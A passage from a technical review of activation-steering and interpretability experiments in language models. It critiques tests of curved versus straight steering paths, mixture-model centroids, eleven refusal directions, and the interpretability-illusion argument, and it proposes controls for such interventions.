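| Task | Distance total, curved | Distance total, straight | R², path found by search | R², straight line |
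|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The reverse test is stronger evidence because the search optimized only the outputs and still moved towards the activation curve. But the target outputs pass through every day on the way, so the search probably has to pass near every day's prototype. The R² also measures fit only in the directions in which the curved path extends, so departures in other directions do not lower it.

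The forward test has a similar weakness. The curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the prototypes for Tuesday and Wednesday. If each prototype produces its own day, the output will visit the days in order even if the network doesn't use the parts of the curve between them. A curve through the same prototypes in a scrambled order would show how much of the effect comes from the prototypes alone.

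The distance score also depends on the order of the days. Suppose the average output for each day gives that day nearly all the probability. An even split between Monday and Tuesday then lies close to the output curve, but an even split between Monday and Thursday lies about 0.35 away (−log √½), although the model may rarely give either answer. The straight path's total for weekdays over 50 steps is 0.93, which is less than three splits like the Monday–Thursday one would add. Most of the straight path therefore gave ordinary answers, and the penalty came from a brief jump.

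The jumps suggest that each day has its own direction at this depth, perhaps in addition to its place on a ring. Suppose the model scores each day by the dot product of the activation with that day's prototype. On a flat ring, the straight path from Monday to Thursday still points towards Tuesday and then Wednesday as it passes the centre, so those days should still score highest in turn, though with less confidence. If the days' directions are instead perpendicular to each other, the midpoint of the path favours Monday and Thursday equally, and the output jumps from one to the other. Separate directions seem plausible so close to the output, where the model has to score seven different words.

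Prototypes can also hide part of the shape that matters. When Wurgaft and colleagues grouped weekday questions in Llama-3.1-70B by the number of days added, the single ring became a stack of rings. Moving around one of the first three rings kept the days in order, but the answers were less certain on the rings for larger additions. Averaging over all the questions would have removed this second dimension.

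In another experiment, the prompt was a long random walk through unrelated words placed on a 5×5 grid, and the model learned from it which words were neighbours. Moving the model's activations along one axis of a fitted sheet moved the predicted word along the same axis of the grid and mostly left its other coordinate unchanged. Pretraining could not have supplied this arrangement, so the result is good evidence that the model uses structure it has just inferred. But the experimenters used the grid coordinates to fit the sheet, so the result does not show that an unsupervised method would have found it.

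Their test on a network that predicts video frames of a small car is harder to interpret. The experimenters calculated the "output", a set of probabilities, from the distances between an activation and the prototypes for each position. The 0.99 correlation between the activation curve and the output curve therefore largely follows from how the output was calculated. The decoded pictures are better evidence because the network itself produced them. In these pictures, the car moved smoothly when the activations followed the curve but became blurred when they followed the straight path.

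### Giving both paths the same dimensions

In the language experiments, the straight and curved paths also differed in how much of the activation they replaced. According to the appendix of *Manifold Steering*, the straight path replaced the whole activation, while the curved path replaced only its 64 largest principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. Some of the unnatural outputs on the straight path could therefore come from the information lost when the whole activation was replaced.

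*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) repeated the four tasks on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B and limited both paths to 64 components. It also added a third path, which follows distances learned from the model's outputs and replaces all 4,096 coordinates. The next table gives each path's average distance from natural outputs, where lower is better, and the probability of the target answer at its end.

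| Task | Distance, straight | Distance, curved | Distance, learned | Target, straight or curved | Target, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 0.0085 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Months | 0.1116 | 0.1152 | 0.0456 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Letters | 0.0261 | 0.0232 | 0.0352 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Ages | 0.1882 | 0.2076 | 0.5308 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

When both paths use the same number of dimensions, the curve's advantage over the straight line nearly disappears. The curve does slightly better on weekdays and letters and slightly worse on months and ages. The weekday result is weak evidence because neither path steered well, and the target was the model's top answer at the end in only 29 percent of cases. The month result is more informative because both paths always ended with the correct month as the top answer, and the straight path was slightly more natural.

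The experiment shows that the amount replaced is a serious confound, but it does not settle the question, because the model version and prompts differed from those in the original. Oozeer and colleagues also trained other versions of their learned path inside the 64 components, and none of the 22 combinations they tested steered better than the straight line. They say that comparing the full learned path with the other two is unfair. The path that replaced the full activation was straight in the original study, where it looked worse, and curved in this one, where it steered better. Neither study varied the shape of the path across the full activation while holding everything else fixed.

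The table also shows why a naturalness score should be read alongside the target's probability: a path that leaves the output almost unchanged will look natural. On ages, the learned path was the least natural of the three, but it gave the target almost six times the probability that the others did.

### Position and local variation in the mixture model

Shafran and colleagues tested their mixture of factor analyzers on two benchmarks of causal variables. The method describes activations by regions, each with a centroid and local directions of variation. RAVEL covers facts about entities, such as the continent, language or country of a place, and the other benchmark covers the position of the correct option in multiple-choice questions. The researchers trained a mask to select the components of the activation that should carry the variable, then intervened on those components and checked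 whether the network's answer changed as it should.

For Gemma-2-2B, they repeated the test with only the centroids available.

| Components | Continent | Language | Country | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroids and local directions | 85.7 | 64.0 | 60.0 | 80.2 |
| Centroids only | 86 | 64 | 59 | 39 |
| Principal components | 70.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 77.9 |
| SAE | 71.7 | 58.9 | 56.1 | 64.9 |
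| Subspace trained with labels | 84.2 | 69.7 | 67.7 | 92.0 |

The region an activation lies in is thus enough for the geographic facts, but the position of an answer depends on variation inside a region. A list of prototypes would have missed that variation, however well the prototypes were placed.

Having fewer components to select from could explain some of the drop. With ten local directions per region, as in the large-scale runs, leaving them out removes ten of every eleven candidates. Fewer candidates do not always hurt, since the RAVEL scores held up without the local directions, but a fairer control would let the mask select from the same number of randomly chosen local directions. The multiple-choice result also shows little advantage for regions, because ordinary principal components did almost as well as the full mixture.

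Shafran and colleagues then used centroids to steer text. After the words "I think that", they moved the activation part of the way towards a centroid,

h* = (1 − α)h + αm_k

and had a language model grade the continuations for fluency and for how well they matched the centroid's theme. They tried 15 values of α for each of 250 random centroids and kept the best. For SAEs, they added a multiple of a feature's direction instead. On Gemma the centroids roughly doubled the median score of the SAEs. On Llama they raised it by about a third, with layer 8 as an exception. Simply prompting the model to discuss the concept beat both, as did a supervised steering method.

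Moving towards a centroid also removes part of the original activation, whereas adding a direction leaves it in place, so the comparison does not isolate the value of regions. It is more telling that steering did not improve steadily as the number of regions rose from 1,000 to 8,000 and then 32,000. More centroids can follow the data much more closely, so steering scores should have risen if they measured how well prototypes trace a shape.

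### Eleven refusal directions and one trade-off

The clearest evidence that distinct geometry need not mean distinct function comes from refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-of-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and other non-compliance. The categories included unsafe requests, requests beyond the model's abilities, questions with missing information, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. Cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety and content policy formed one group, and those for missing abilities or information formed another.

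Each direction came from only 32 prompts per class, so sampling noise also lowers the cosines. In the earlier noisy example, where the true difference has length 1, two independent estimates of the same direction from 32 prompts per class would have a cosine of about 0.62. Where a category had enough prompts, Joad and colleagues drew separate sets from it to check that its direction was stable. The grouping by type of refusal also suggests that the differences are not all noise.

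Yet steering with any of these directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. As the steering strength rose, the model refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, with the same trade-off for every direction. The directions differed mainly in how the model refused, for example by citing a policy, asking for missing details or deflecting.

Joad and colleagues explain this with features from SAEs. Many of the features that are active during refusal are common to several categories and form a shared core, while others belong to particular styles or subjects. A simple model shows how a shared core produces both results. Let c be a common direction and u_1, …, u_11 perpendicular directions for style, all of length 1:

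v_i = (c + u_i)/√2

The cosine between any two of the v_i is exactly 0.5, so a plot of 11 prototypes would show 11 well-separated points. But if only movement along c affects whether the model refuses, all 11 directions affect refusal equally, since each moves the activation along c by 71 percent of its length.

In this model, refusal counts cannot show that there are 11 directions, and a high refusal rate for each direction is no evidence that the 11 points matter. A test of whether the directions have separate roles has to measure something that should differ between them, such as the type of refusal. The model is also too simple. The directions are not fully interchangeable, as Joad and colleagues used other interventions and found differences between categories that steering had hidden.

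### Effects from places where activations never go

An intervention can even change the output in the expected way through a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that has three hidden units and simply returns its input x:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

Only the third unit carries the signal from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

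Suppose we run the network on x = 1, which gives h = (1, 0, 1), and copy in the value from a run on x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The new hidden state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The intervention used the variation in the disconnected unit to switch on the silent one, creating a state that no input ever produces. The output therefore wrongly suggests that the intervention found where the network stores x.

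Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete a sentence like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave some milk to", where the correct next word is "Mary". A signal about the order of the names helps the model choose it. They copied activations from a sentence with the names in the opposite order and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where a 100 percent reduction removes the preference.

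| What they copied | Reduction |
|---|---|
| The whole hidden layer of one block | −8% |
| One direction in that layer, found by search | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| One direction in the activation passed between blocks, found by search | 140.7% |

Copying a single direction within the hidden layer had a large effect on the preference, but copying the whole layer did not reduce it. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output eliminated most of that effect. The direction in the last row kept most of its effect in a similar check (127.5 percent), so such interventions can also find a signal that the model uses.

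Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. The first objection has some merit, because Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the hidden units of the three-unit network gives the misleading direction the role of the genuine one. But they argue that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix different components.

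Both checks are useful for prototypes. The first is whether replacing the whole activation has at least a comparable effect. The second is whether the changed activation is about as close to real activations as they are to each other. K-means prototypes have less of this risk than directions found by search, because k-means doesn't use the model's output. But the risk returns when a researcher tries many combinations of prototypes and keeps those with the largest effect.

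### Controls for an intervention on prototypes

Random directions are a weak control because, in a space of 4,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only 0.016 with the direction that separates two classes. A better control is to divide the same examples into random groups of the same sizes as the fitted clusters and use the group means as prototypes.

Suppose 200 examples of a concept are split at random into four groups of 50, the class difference has length 1, and the noise variance is 10. Even if the groups have no structure, the difference between each group's mean and the exact mean of the other class has a cosine of about 0.91 with the true class direction. Four random prototypes should therefore steer the model almost as well as the class mean. Fitted prototypes have to steer better than these random ones before any of their success can be attributed to their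 arrangement.

The fitted and control interventions should also change the same number of dimensions. Four directions can change more of an activation than one, and replacing all 4,096 coordinates can carry over information that 64 components leave out. If four prototypes have a larger effect than a single direction, a fair comparison would use four directions from PCA or from random groups.

Trying many interventions and keeping the best one inflates its score by chance. Suppose all the interventions are equally effective, and each measured success rate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of 10 will look about 8 points better than it is, and the best of 1,000 about 16 points better. Choosing 4 prototypes out of 16 allows 1,820 combinations. The baseline should therefore get the same number of tries, and the final score should come from prompts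 that were not used to choose the intervention. In the steering test by Shafran and colleagues, the SAEs got more tries than the centroids because the experimenters tested both signs of every SAE feature, so extra search cannot explain why the centroids did better.

Moving an activation straight from Monday to Thursday on the weekday ring takes it 2.2 times as far as moving it from Monday to Tuesday, so a stronger effect may reflect only the longer distance. A control should move the activation equally far in another direction, and the researcher should report the activation's length after the move, because the next block rescales it. Gupta and colleagues used this kind of control, comparing moves along the weekday ring with equally long moves off it.
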